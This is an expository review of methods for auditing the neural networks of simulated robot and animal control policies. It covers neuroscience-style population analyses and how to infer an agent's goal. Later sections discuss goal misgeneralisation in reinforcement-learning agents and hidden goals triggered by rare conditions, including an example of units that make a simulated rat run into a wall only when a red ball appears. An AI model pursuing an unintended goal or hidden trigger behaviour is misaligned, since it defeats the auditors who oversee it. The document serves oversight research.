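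For a recurrent walking policy, an auditor could nudge the network's state at 20 points in the stride, both along its path and by the same distance in random directions. For nudges along the path, the predicted shift in timing is the length of the nudge divided by the speed of the state at that point. If random nudges shift the gait just as much, or the measured shifts don't follow the predictions, the loop in the plot is a poor account of what sets the robot's timing.

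## What changes when the units are artificial

Neuroscientists can use facts about cells and muscles to rule out many explanations of their recordings before running any analysis. Those facts may not hold for an artificial policy. The table lists six such facts, each with an inference that relies on it.

| Constraint in animals | Inference that relies on it | Why it may fail for a policy |
|---|---|---|
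| Neurons are noisy | A circuit that generates its own pattern must keep its activity untangled, or noise would push it off course | A noiseless network can respond differently to states that are almost identical |
| Firing costs energy | A large pattern of activity probably has a use | Activity is free unless training penalises it |
| Signals take time to travel | Activity at the start of a reach can't come from feedback | Feedback can arrive at the next time step |
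| Most neurons either excite or inhibit their targets | The balance between the two kinds of cell explains how activity grows and dies away | One unit can excite some units and inhibit others |
| Firing rates have a floor and a ceiling | No single neuron can dominate the population | Some artificial units have no ceiling |
| Muscles respond slowly | Activity that leads the movement is a command or a prediction | A simulated motor can apply a new torque at once |

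Noise matters most for tangling. In the earlier figure of eight, a third signal separated the two passes through the centre. If that signal were a thousand times smaller, the two states would be 0.002 apart, but their rates of change would still differ by 2. A noiseless network could follow this path with a rule whose output changes by 1,000 per unit of distance. The path's tangling would still be about 40, the same as with no third signal. High tangling in a simulated policy therefore doesn't prove that the pattern comes from outside the network.

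The argument from delay depends on timings reported in *A neural network that finds a naturalistic solution* (Sussillo, Churchland and colleagues, 2015). Activity in motor cortex leads the hand by about 150 milliseconds. Feedback then needs at least 25 milliseconds to influence the cortex, and more than 50 to reflect the current goal. So for roughly 200 milliseconds, feedback from the reach can't explain what the neurons do. In a simulated robot that runs at 50 steps per second, the network may read the result of its own torque 20 milliseconds later, so the equivalent period is a single step.

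Many simulated animals also have no muscles. Almani and colleagues note that much of the recent work on whole-body models uses direct joint control. Adding limits can make a model more lifelike. In a simulated mouse forelimb, Leonardis, Thanawalla and colleagues (2025) found that simulated muscle activity predicted real recordings better when the size of the control signals was restricted (*Massively Parallel Imitation Learning of Mouse Forelimb Musculoskeletal Reaching Dynamics*). Physical robots have noisy sensors and slow motors, but these shape the network only if they were present in training. The auditor should find out which of the six constraints applied during training.

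### Networks trained to be simple

Sussillo and colleagues trained recurrent networks of 300 units to produce the muscle activity of two monkeys during 27 kinds of reach. Each network received a hold signal and a constant input specific to the coming reach. The movement started when the hold signal was removed. They did not train the networks to match the monkeys' neural activity. To test how much constraints on the networks matter, they trained two for each monkey, one with penalties on large weights, high firing rates and complicated dynamics, and one without these penalties.

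Both kinds of network reproduced the muscle activity equally well, with an error of 7% for one monkey and 3% for the other, but they differed internally. The table gives the jPCA results for the first monkey.

| Measure | Motor cortex | Network with penalties | Network without penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit of the rotation-only rule | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.35 |
| Turns per second in the three planes | 2.1, 1.3, 0.9 | 2.4, 1.6, 0.9 | 1.3, 0.8, 0.6 |
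| Variance in the three planes | 45% | 50% | 41% |

The network with penalties had a single fixed point during movement, and its activity rotated around that point for every reach. The network without penalties had very many approximate fixed points.

Sussillo and colleagues also used canonical correlation analysis, which reweights the units of two systems to find the patterns they share. It returns these patterns in pairs, from most to least correlated. Over the first ten pairs, the average correlation with motor cortex was 0.74 for the network with penalties. It was between 0.49 and 0.59 for the alternatives, which included the network without penalties, models tuned to the hand's movement, and an untrained network. Without the untrained network for comparison, an auditor might take a correlation of 0.59 for a real likeness.

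Snapshots from a further round of training separate the effect of the penalties from that of the task. In the second half of training, the error in the muscle activity rose very slightly, while the network's resemblance to motor cortex kept increasing. A network fully trained without the penalties resembled the cortex only slightly more than an untrained one did, so learning to produce the muscle activity wasn't enough to create the resemblance.

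The penalty on complicated dynamics is the average, over all times and conditions, of

‖∂(Wh)/∂x‖²

where x is the units' activity, h is their output after a function that limits it, and W holds the recurrent weights. The expression adds up the squares of all the entries in the matrix of derivatives. It is large when a small change in activity causes a large change in the signals that the units send one another.

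This penalty contains no term for rotation, yet it can favour the kind of rotation that jPCA detects. Consider two linear rules for a pair of units:

[[0, −1], [1, 0]] and [[0, −2], [0.5, 0]]

Two linear rules can take the state through a full cycle in the same time, one around a circle and the other around an ellipse twice as long as it is wide. The squared entries of the rule's matrix add up to 2 for the circle and 4.25 for the ellipse, so a penalty on squared entries is smaller for the circle. jPCA's rotation-only rule explains all of the motion around the circle but only 64% of the motion around the ellipse. Limiting how sharply a rule's output changes with the state also tends to lower tangling.

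The trained networks are nonlinear and had to produce real muscle activity, so this calculation can't fully explain why their activity rotated. But it shows that a resemblance to motor cortex can come partly from the training objective. Almani and colleagues report that this penalty was very helpful in producing brain-like activity.

Sussillo and colleagues instead suggest that activity in motor cortex may rotate because rotation is a simple and robust way to generate commands. Their tests offer some support, since the network with penalties made much smaller errors when they added noise to the preparatory inputs or altered the connections. If this advantage is general, evolution and a penalty could produce similar solutions for the same reason.

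A rotation fit of 0.35 could be a reason to suspect that a policy is fragile, which an auditor can test directly by adding noise. It is not evidence that the policy controls its body badly, since both networks produced the right output.

### Reward, instruction and experience

The learning method also affects whether a network's activity resembles the brain's. In networks controlling a simulated primate arm, *Brain-like neural dynamics for behavioral control develop through reinforcement learning* compared learning from reward with supervised learning, which corrects a network's output against a known target. Only the reward-trained networks matched recordings from monkeys, both in the arrangement of their activity and in how it changed over time. The match depended on realistic arm mechanics.

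Small disturbances to the networks' activity died out in the supervised networks, but many persisted in the reward-trained networks without growing or shrinking much. Only the reward-trained networks adapted to a disturbance of the movement in much the same way as the monkeys.

Supervised training can also produce brain-like activity, as it did in Sussillo and colleagues' networks. Those networks had no simulated arm and received no feedback, and only the ones trained with penalties closely resembled the cortex. The comparison between learning methods holds for the particular arm, penalties and similarity measures in each study.

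Training experience can matter as much. In *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap*, Bu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used supervised learning to teach networks of 100 units to move a simulated arm between many pairs of points. They compared these with networks trained only on reaches from a few central points to a ring of targets. To score the similarity to monkey cortex, they fitted a linear rule to each system's activity, rotated one rule to match the other as closely as possible, and measured the remaining difference.

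On reaches from the centre, the network with the most varied practice had a distance of 0.032 from the monkeys, while networks that had practised only those reaches averaged 0.076. The ranking reversed when the arm had to make two reaches in a planned sequence. A network trained from scratch on several versions of that task had a distance of 0.025, compared with 0.067 to 0.100 for the networks with broad practice in single reaches.

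For reaches from the centre, all the networks matched the monkeys well in the first three pairs of patterns from canonical correlation analysis, and differences appeared only from the fourth pair onwards. Comparing two policies only in a three-dimensional plot could therefore miss the effect of training.

Kononov, Pospelov and colleagues (2025) found that the learning method affects a network's dynamics even when the network has no body to control. In *Emergence of hybrid computational dynamics through reinforcement learning*, they trained networks to judge one of two noisy signals and ignore the other, depending on a cue. They then held the signals constant and observed the networks' activity. Supervised networks nearly always settled at a fixed point, while reward-trained networks often kept oscillating, especially when the signals were ambiguous. The oscillations were more common when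 training had started from a wider range of random weights.

This complicates the test of holding a policy's input constant. Many of the networks oscillated on their own, even though the decision task involves no rhythmic movement. If a walking policy keeps oscillating under constant input, the auditor still has to show that the oscillation sets the pace of the legs, for example by nudging the oscillation and measuring when the feet land.

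### Different solutions to the same task

Networks with the same architecture and learning method can learn qualitatively different solutions to the same task. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) found this on several tasks, using identical training settings. The solutions fell into a handful of classes, and a network's activity on familiar inputs only partly predicted its class. Two policies could therefore look alike in every recording of ordinary behaviour and still follow different rules.

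In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) studied this variety by comparing the weights, activity dynamics and behaviour of 3,400 recurrent networks across four tasks. Networks that performed similarly could have very different internal solutions. As Huang and Rajan (2026) explain in a summary with the same title, the tasks tested memory and decision-making, so the amount of variety may differ in networks that control bodies.

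Only some of this variety matters to an auditor. *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy* (2026) notes that comparing weights or dynamics shows only how widely the solutions are spread. Huang and colleagues' behavioural measure is more informative because it compares the networks' errors on inputs absent from training. For a body, the paper suggests taking commands that already work and replaying them under a new load, a changed inertia or a damaged sensory nerve. An auditor could similarly test two walking policies by having the body carry the same heavy backpack under each. If the policies stumble in different ways, the difference inside them has practical consequences.

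Some patterns recur across trained networks. *Motor cortex activity across movement speeds is predicted by network-level strategies* reports that networks trained to produce the muscle activity of cycling reached solutions with a consistent form. Producing a smooth rhythm at different speeds may allow fewer solutions than choosing the right answer at the end of a trial. In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026), networks learned to switch between three rhythms. The units behind the slowest rhythm stayed relatively independent in most training runs, while other parts of the solution varied.

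Retraining shows how general a pattern is. Suppose an auditor trains ten networks from different random starting weights and finds the pattern in all ten. With 95% confidence, the share of such networks that have it is at least 0.05^(1/10), or 74%. To raise that bound to 95%, the pattern would have to appear in 59 networks out of 59. These figures support a claim about the training method, but the policy in the robot still needs its own tests because it may be one of the exceptions.

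### Shared dynamics in animals, and their limits

Neural dynamics differ less between animals of one species than these results might suggest. In *Preserved neural dynamics across animals performing similar behaviour*, Safaie, Chang and colleagues (2023) recorded from the motor cortex of three monkeys and applied canonical correlation analysis to the ten leading principal components of each session. When different monkeys made the same reaches, their neural activity was nearly as similar as activity from two sets of trials in one monkey. A decoder trained to predict one monkey's hand movements from these shared patterns also worked well on another monkey.

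The correlations far exceeded those for tensor maximum entropy surrogates, so smoothness and overall correlation can't explain them. The results also held for mice that reached for and pulled a joystick, though with lower correlations. The mice moved less consistently, and animals that behaved more alike had more similar neural activity.

Similar behaviour is not enough to produce similar activity. Safaie and colleagues trained artificial networks to reproduce the monkeys' reaches, and penalised some of them for having the same dynamics as networks trained without the penalty. The two kinds of network moved the hand in much the same way, but their activity clearly differed. They conclude that animals share their dynamics because they share a plan for how brains develop. Artificial policies have no such plan in common, although a shared architecture and training procedure might play a similar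 part.

Canonical correlation analysis also ignores how large each pattern is. Suppose the two units of one policy follow cos(t) and sin(t), and those of another follow cos(t) and 0.01 sin(t). Both canonical correlations equal 1, because reweighting makes the small signal as large as the others. But jPCA would find a circle in one policy and almost a straight line in the other, and a little noise would hide the small signal.

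Shared dynamics across animals also don't extend to every movement. In *Neural population dynamics in motor cortex are different for reach and grasp*, Suresh, Goodman and colleagues (2020) had a robot bring objects, in 35 combinations of object and orientation, to monkeys that kept their arms still and shaped their hands to grasp them. Before contact, rotations in motor cortex activity were weak or absent. A linear model not restricted to rotation also predicted the activity far less well than it did during reaching.

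Cleaning up the recordings with a method that finds nonlinear dynamics in single trials raised the accuracy of a readout of the hand's movement during reaching from an R² of 0.57 to 0.93. The method brought little improvement during grasping, when activity in motor cortex was also at least as tangled as the hand's movement and about as tangled as activity in somatosensory cortex, which mainly receives signals.

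Suresh and colleagues suggest that grasping may depend more on input from elsewhere in the brain. They can't rule out dynamics in more dimensions than their samples of neurons could reveal. Either way, healthy monkeys grasp well without rotations, the best-known signature of motor control. An auditor who required rotations in a robot hand's policy would be requiring something that motor cortex doesn't show during grasping.

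### A network that predicts a rat's brain

In *A virtual rodent predicts the structure of neural activity across behaviours*, Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues (2024) trained a network to make a later version of the simulated rat reproduce the movements of real rats. They then used the network's activity to predict the activity of neurons recorded from the same rats, in motor cortex and in the striatum, a deeper region involved in selecting and controlling actions.

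The network predicted neural activity better than any feature of the rats' movements did. This fits the idea that both regions compute inverse dynamics, the forces required for a desired movement. The network's variability also predicted how neural variability differed between behaviours.

In 2025, the researchers published an *Author Correction* because a bug had removed some of the recorded spikes, which led them to leave out many usable neurons. The corrected data contain 2,654 units from the striatum, up from 1,249, and 1,177 from motor cortex, up from 843. The findings and effect sizes stayed much the same.

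A network's success at predicting a brain's activity is good evidence about what the brain computes, but it doesn't guarantee how the network's policy will behave. The prediction depends on a readout fitted to the neurons, and this readout can use network activity that has little effect on the simulated body. The prediction also covers only the behaviour in the recordings. Suppose a few units were added to the network that stay silent until a red ball appears and then make the simulated rat run into a wall. If no recording included a red ball, the network would predict the neurons exactly as well as before.

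Success on short recordings also does not guarantee reliable control. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) developed *MIMIC-MJX*, an open-source successor to the training method, and trained a rat controller on five-second clips. In a longer test, about 75% of runs were still following the real rat's movements after half a minute, so the controller generalised well beyond its training clips. After two minutes, only about 40% were still doing so, and the rest had strayed too far from the rat's posture.

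The same software can train controllers for bodies driven by torques or by muscles. A researcher could train controllers to make the same movements with both kinds of body and see which patterns of activity depend on the muscles.

### Can these methods explain a known machine?

Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording raised a more basic doubt in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017). They simulated the MOS 6502, a chip that engineers understand completely, while it ran the video games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. They then studied it with methods from neuroscience, as if nobody knew how it worked.

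When Jonas and Kording removed transistors from a chip one at a time, some removals stopped one game and left the others running. Each of these transistors performs only a small logical step that many programs could use, so it would be misleading to call one a *Donkey Kong* transistor, as a neuroscientist might. Some transistors also appeared to be tuned to the brightness of the screen. Dimensionality reduction recovered patterns related to the chip's clock and its memory reads and writes, but these patterns didn't show how the chip runs a game. They concluded that the methods find structure in the data without giving the kind of understanding an engineer has.

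The original simulated rat from Merel and colleagues is a more hopeful case, because similar methods recovered the known division between its core and policy layers. This result is still coarse, because it doesn't reveal the steps of a computation.

Sussillo and colleagues made a finer check by measuring the rotations of their network with penalties in two ways. They calculated them directly from the network's connections, by linearising it around its fixed point, and estimated them from activity alone with jPCA. The three leading frequencies and the planes of rotation agreed closely, so in this case a population method recovered part of a known mechanism.

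jPCA and tangling assume that nearby states change in similar ways, which helps explain these results. That assumption can fail for a chip, because its transistors switch abruptly between two values and what happens next can depend on a single bit in memory. Most policies are smooth functions because training by gradients requires it, and the network with penalties was simpler still. The methods are probably less reliable for a policy that switches sharply between modes, such as one that stops a reach when a single word in its instruction changes.

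The *Donkey Kong* transistor also shows the value of stating a claim narrowly. Removing the transistor stops the game, but the transistor is not specific to *Donkey Kong*, as running more programs could reveal. An auditor could make a similar mistake about a unit that seems to serve only one of a robot's tasks, and should therefore silence the unit in tasks that were not used to select it.

### Setting new thresholds

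Many of the methods don't depend on biology. Fixed-point analysis, readouts tested on held-out trials, surrogate data, silencing with random controls and replacing activity all compare a network with itself or with altered versions of itself. jPCA and tangling are also just calculations on recorded activity. Biology matters when someone uses a number from an animal to decide what counts as normal, and those numbers need replacing when the units are artificial.

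| Standard from animals | Replacement for a policy |
|---|---|
| A rotation fit of about 0.6 | The range of fits in surrogate data, untrained copies and retrained copies |
| Rotations at 1 to 3 turns per second | The frequencies of the robot's own limbs and strides |
| About 200 milliseconds without feedback | The measured time from a change in a sensor reading to a change in the layer |
| Less tangling in cortex than in muscles | The amount of noise the policy tolerates before its movement gets worse |
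| Correlations between animals | Correlations between two halves of the policy's own trials, and between trials with mismatched movements |

The auditor can run a simple noise test by adding random values to the recurrent state at every step, starting at 1% of each unit's normal variation and doubling the amount until the robot's performance drops. If one policy fails at 2% and another at 32%, the test has directly measured a difference in robustness, for which tangling is only indirect evidence. How much noise the robot must tolerate depends on its sensors and motors.

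## Inferring what the agent is trying to achieve

A policy can tolerate noise and still pursue the wrong outcome. To describe what it is trying to achieve, an auditor has to distinguish three things. The training reward is the number that training adjusted the policy to increase. The policy's goal is the outcome that its behaviour tends to bring about, including in situations it never met in training. The target of a movement is the place or posture that the movement is currently heading towards.

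In training, the simulated rat receives a reward for each blue orb it collects in its maze. Its goal could be blue orbs, anything blue, or unexplored corners. Its immediate target might be a patch of floor a few steps ahead, and any of the three goals could lead it there.

The same problem arises with an arm. Suppose a readout recovers exactly where the arm will reach, and that point is the position of a dirty cup. The policy might be clearing away dirty dishes, picking up cups, or picking up whatever is nearest. Changing the network's activity so that the arm reaches somewhere else would show that the activity sets the target, but not why the target was the cup.

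### Why recordings leave the goal open

The case against reading a goal from recordings has three premises:

1. A claim about a goal is partly a claim about what the agent would do in situations it has not met.
2. Recordings cover only situations it has met.
3. Several goals usually fit the agent's behaviour in those situations equally well.

If all three premises hold, we can't tell from recordings alone which goal the policy has. Someone could reject the first premise by treating a goal as a summary of past behaviour, but that summary wouldn't help anyone decide whether to put the robot in a new building.

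The second premise applies to neural activity as well as behaviour, but not to the weights, which determine the network's response to any input. The third premise is a matter of degree, because more varied recordings are consistent with fewer goals. An auditor can therefore avoid the argument's conclusion by working out what the weights do or by testing the agent in new situations.

### Two rewards with the same best policy

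Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) identified its central difficulty, which is that any observed policy is optimal for a large set of rewards. The extreme case is a reward of zero everywhere, for which every policy is optimal.

A less trivial example is a robot in a corridor with three squares, A, B and C. It can step left, step right or stay put, and the episode ends when it reaches C. Each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by γ = 0.9.

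| Move | Reward 1 | Reward 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 0.9 |
| B to C | 1 | 0 |
| B to A | 0 | −1 |
| Stay in A | 0 | 0 |
| Stay in B | 0 | −0.1 |

Starting from A, walking straight to C earns 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 under reward 1 and 0.9 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.9 under reward 2. Waiting or turning back earns less under both, so the best policy is always to step right, even though reward 1 is given for reaching the end and reward 2 for reaching the middle.

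Reward 2 comes from reward 1 by a rule called potential shaping:

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the present state, a is the action and s′ is the next state. The function Φ can take any value in each state except a final one, where it must be zero. In the corridor, Φ is 1 at B and 0 elsewhere. Potential shaping never changes which policies are best, whatever the environment, so an auditor can treat the two rewards as the same goal.

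Other ambiguities do matter, because they disappear only when the agent's surroundings change. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out exactly what different kinds of data leave undetermined about the reward. We can learn almost nothing about the reward in states an optimal agent never visits from the paths it takes, except that it could not earn more reward overall by leaving its usual route.

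The reward can be ambiguous in familiar states too. Suppose a robot's foot lands to the left or right of a stone with equal probability. One reward gives 1 for either landing, and another gives 3 for left and −1 for right. Both average 1, so an auditor can't tell them apart by watching the robot's behaviour. If a new foot lands on the left 90% of the time, the averages become 1 and 2.6. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the results of an action change, a reward that fits the old behaviour perfectly can have any average in the new setting. The proof requires rewards that depend on where an action leads.

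One advantage of auditing an artificial policy is that the network's output often gives the probability of every action, including those the agent rarely takes. If those probabilities follow a standard formula, in which better actions are exponentially more likely, they determine the reward up to potential shaping and the kind of averaging in the foot example. A trained policy may not follow this formula, though. Data from several environments can narrow the possibilities further.

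### A coin at the end of the level

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left end of a level, dodges obstacles and earns its only reward by collecting a coin at the right end. The layouts vary, so an agent can't succeed by memorising its moves. But in every level, collecting the coin and reaching the right end require the same behaviour.

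Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on such levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still dodged enemies and obstacles but generally ignored the coin and went on to the end. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but uses them to pursue something other than the reward it was trained on.

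The success rate alone would not show whether the agent was seeking the coin. In *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, an agent trained with the coin always at the end of the level collected it in 59.13% of levels when the coin was moved. A baseline that ignored the coin collected it in 55.50%, because the coin often lies on the way to the end. The small difference could come from the trained agent's skill at staying alive.

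Moving the coin gave evidence against the goal of reaching it, but the agent could still have had another goal, such as moving right or reaching the end wall. To distinguish between these two, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent kept going through the wall all 114 times it got there, which favours moving right as the goal.

The critic, which estimates future reward, suggested a different goal. Its estimates were highest when the agent stood just in front of the wall, and they did not clearly change when the agent saw a coin. An auditor who inferred the goal from the critic would have concluded that the agent was trying to reach the wall and predicted that it would stop there.

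Langosco and colleagues also offer a way to distinguish a wrong goal from incompetence. They compare how probable the agent's path τ is under two broad explanations. One treats the agent as pursuing some reward R from a list:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) · p(R)

The second explanation replaces the list of rewards with a list of fixed policies that have no goal. In a small grid world, one policy walked to the goal's old position, and its path was about 8 million times as probable under the first explanation as under the second. Another policy had only memorised its moves and got stuck when it started from a new point. It fitted the second explanation slightly better. The calculation needs a list of possible goals and soon becomes impractical in larger environments.

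Agents in other games also learned substitutes for the intended goal. In one, agents were rewarded for opening chests in mazes where keys were scarce. When keys were plentiful, they went out of their way to collect every key. In another, agents trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time.

That last result looks like a preference for colour over shape. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that the agents that seemed to prefer shape were choosing according to which of the screen's colour channels their network happened to use to detect the object, and this could vary with the random seed. The experimenters had supplied the category "shape", and the test with the gem had not included the colour-channel explanation.

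### How much variety in training is enough

In Langosco and colleagues' experiments, putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, replicated the original result and found that spreading the coin over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for agents to collect it anywhere. When Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze, the agents kept relying on its location until the cheese was spread over quite a large region. The variety needed in one game is therefore a poor guide to what another game needs.

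*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) turns the coin example into a test of intention. If an agent acts in order to get the coin, it should change its behaviour when it is certain to get the coin anyway. The agent trained on coins in a fixed position doesn't change its behaviour, so by this definition it did not intend to get the coin. The agent trained on varied positions no longer travels to the end of the level when a coin is directly in front of it. An auditor could run the same test on a cleaning robot by putting the dirty cup in the sink before the robot starts.

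### Looking for the goal inside the network

The strongest reply to the argument from recordings is that a network may contain a variable that represents its goal. If an auditor can find that variable, and changing it changes the behaviour to match, the auditor has evidence about a mechanism that should also operate in new situations.

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, tried this on one of Langosco and colleagues' agents. During training, the cheese was always in the 5-by-5 region at the top right of the maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner.

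The agent's choice between the cheese and the corner was partly predictable without examining the network's internals. In about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the two separated, a regression on three distances predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the agent would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. Even after allowing for the number of steps, the agent was more likely to reach the cheese when it was closer in a straight line. Neither "seeks the cheese" nor "seeks the corner" describes this policy well on its own.

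The network processes its image in channels, each of which is a grid of units laid out like a map. Halfway through the network, Mini and colleagues found that 11 of the 128 channels were active at the cheese's position. When they replaced these channels' activity with activity from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else, the agent's most likely action at the fork changed in 40% of cases. It changed in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes.

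Changing just one of the layer's 32,768 activations often sent the agent towards the matching part of the maze. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better than editing one, but moving the cheese itself worked better than either, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese.

These channels clearly affect behaviour, but they encode the location of the cheese, which is only a possible target. The agent sometimes ignored the edited location, just as it sometimes ignored real cheese, so an auditor can't tell from the channels' contents alone whether the agent will go there. To identify the goal, the auditor would also have to find what determines whether the agent heads for the cheese or the corner.

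### Plans in a box-pushing game

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Researchers have studied a recurrent network that learned to play Sokoban well from reward alone, without a built-in model of the game.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) fitted linear readouts to the network's activity at each square of the board. One readout predicted the direction from which the agent would next enter the square, and the other predicted which way the agent would next push a box off that square. Together, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to marked squares. The routes became more accurate when the network had extra time before its first move.

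To test whether the network used these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long route, and added activity that represented the long one. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route, depending on which of the network's three layers they changed.

| Route changed | Fitted readouts | Random readouts |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own path | 90 to 99% | 28 to 34% |
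| A box's path | 56 to 81% | 4 to 32% |

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports a harder test on difficult standard levels. The readout predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead. Changing the planned direction of a box changed the agent's action accordingly in 49.3% of cases on average. Changing a different readout, of which marked square the agent would fill next, had the intended effect in only 4.6% of cases.

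When the researchers stopped forcing a poor plan on the network, it usually formed a better one and went on to solve the puzzle. Whatever steers the network towards a solution must therefore lie outside the plan they edited. They found no representation of how valuable each plan was and left identifying the network's goal to later research.

The agent sometimes walks in a circle early in a level, which gives it time to plan, even though each step reduces its reward by 0.1. Making the network wait six steps before acting removed about 75% of these early circles, and its plans improved faster during circles than at other times. Behaviour alone would also be misleading here, because the agent might seem indifferent to the penalty or fond of walking.

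In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) analysed the weights as well as recordings. They found channels in which high activity at a square means that a box or the agent will move from that square in a particular direction. The connections between these channels extend a route one square at a time, forwards from boxes and backwards from marked squares. Obstacles produce negative activity, which travels back along a route and removes it. When two routes compete, the more active one suppresses the other.

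This mechanism differs from the training reward. The reward penalizes every step, so a longer route should score lower, but activity in these channels doesn't reflect a route's length. The network usually takes the shorter route because that route connects to the box sooner. The researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes, which is unexpected given the reward. They also strengthened the route-extending connections by a factor of 1.4, and the network, which had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, then solved a 40-by-40 level.

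This evidence for goal variables comes closest to answering the argument from recordings, because the weights operate on every board. It still explains how the network gets boxes to marked squares more fully than why it does so. Sokoban also makes the analysis unusually easy, because the network's units represent the visible grid square by square. A legged robot's network has no such map to compare with its activity.

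### Pursuit of a moving target

Redman, Dinc and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive pursuit emerges in high-dimensional recurrent neural networks*, trained recurrent networks to steer a pursuer to catch a moving target. Each network received the starting positions of the pursuer and target, along with the target's velocity at each step, and controlled the pursuer's velocity. Supervised training minimised the distance between pursuer and target at the end of each trial. A quarter of the targets followed one of a few familiar routes, and the rest moved semi-randomly.

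The networks learned to cut across corners in the target's route. On familiar routes in an arena 1 metre wide, they typically finished 1.8 centimetres from the target, while a control that always moved towards the target's present position, at the same speed, finished 7.7 centimetres away. With the velocity input masked at half of the time steps, the networks still came within about 10 centimetres of randomly moving targets. This shows that they can carry an estimate of the target across gaps in the input. Because they were trained with masked input, it does not show that the same pursuit would continue through an unfamiliar interruption.

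About 36% of the units responded to the target's position relative to the pursuer. Silencing the most strongly tuned units harmed pursuit more than silencing random ones, and silencing the most weakly tuned units harmed it less, so the network depends on this information. But an agent that flees the target or follows it at a fixed distance would need the same information, so this dependence doesn't show what the agent is trying to achieve.

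The training objective clearly affected the networks' behaviour. When Redman and colleagues trained them to minimise their average distance from the target throughout the trial, they mostly chased its current position. The other objective might also be described as "catch the target", but the two produce different paths whenever the target is about to turn.

The study also predicted a behaviour in mice before it had been seen. In an arena where a target that leaves on one side reappears on the other, the networks moved to the side where it would reappear and waited. Redman and colleagues then trained mice in a similar arena, and the mice did the same. This prediction came from the networks' behaviour, so it doesn't show that analysing a network's activity can predict what that network will do.

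This work makes little use of population dynamics, meaning rotations, tangling and fixed points. The maze network has no recurrent layer. The Sokoban network is recurrent and its plans develop over time, but the studies of it used readouts, edits and weights. Redman and colleagues measured how many dimensions the activity occupied and found that anticipation appeared only when the connections allowed enough dimensions. That links a population measure to a strategy, but the networks with fewer dimensions were pursuing too.

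### What the simulated rat's designers could check

Merel and colleagues connected rotations to something like a goal. In the simulated rat's maze task, activity in the two leading planes that jPCA found in the core tracked the rat's arrival at an orb and its discovery of new ones.

They could also check their analysis against the known training objectives, which they called "a rare ground truth". This check validates the analysis as a way to recover the job that training gave each part, but it can't validate a claim about what the rat is after, because the coin agents show that a policy can pursue something other than its training objective. Rotations that follow the discovery of orbs would be consistent with the rat seeking either orbs or unexplored corners, where new orbs tend to be. Placing an orb where the rat can see it, in a corridor it has just searched, would distinguish between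 the two.

### Goals that appear only under rare conditions

A policy can pursue one outcome almost all the time and another when some unusual condition holds. If the condition arises in one episode in 10,000, an auditor who records 1,000 episodes has about a 10% chance of seeing it at all. The internal activity that produces the second outcome may also be absent from the recordings, in which case a better readout would not help.

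Ordinary training does little to prevent this. If the coin is away from the end in one level in 1,000, an agent that always ignores it loses at most 0.1% of its average reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies training that instead tries to minimise regret in the worst kind of level. Regret is the gap between the reward an agent gets in a level and the most it could have got. In the unusual levels, an agent that ignores the coin has a regret equal to the coin's full value, however rare those levels are.

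The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation can occur when training approximately maximises average reward, but not when it approximately minimises worst-case regret. In its grid-world experiments, existing regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary training, though they didn't always find the policy the theory requires. The guarantee covers only the levels that training can generate.

An auditor can search for situations instead of sampling them, by varying the environment to find the settings in which two rival goals would lead to the most different behaviour. Analysing the weights can suggest where to look. If some units are silent in every recording but have strong connections to the output, the auditor can search for inputs that activate them.

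### A test that would count

An internal analysis is credible evidence of an agent's goal if it predicts behaviour in new situations, before anyone has seen that behaviour, more accurately than past behaviour alone does. The maze network is a natural test case because the regression on distances already gives a baseline of 82.4%.

The auditor would proceed as follows:

1. Fit the best available behavioural model to recorded choices, using the layout of the maze and everything the agent did.
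2. Build a second model that also uses the internal analysis, for example the activity of the 11 channels on the agent's first step.
3. Create mazes of a kind that neither model has met, such as ones with two pieces of cheese, or with the way to the top right corner blocked.
4. Write down both models' predictions for each maze.
5. Run the agent and compare.

Suppose the behavioural model is right in 410 of 500 new mazes and the internal model in 440. To compare them, we count the mazes where only one model is right. If the internal model alone is right in 50 and the behavioural model alone in 20, a split that uneven would arise by chance less than once in 1,000 tests.

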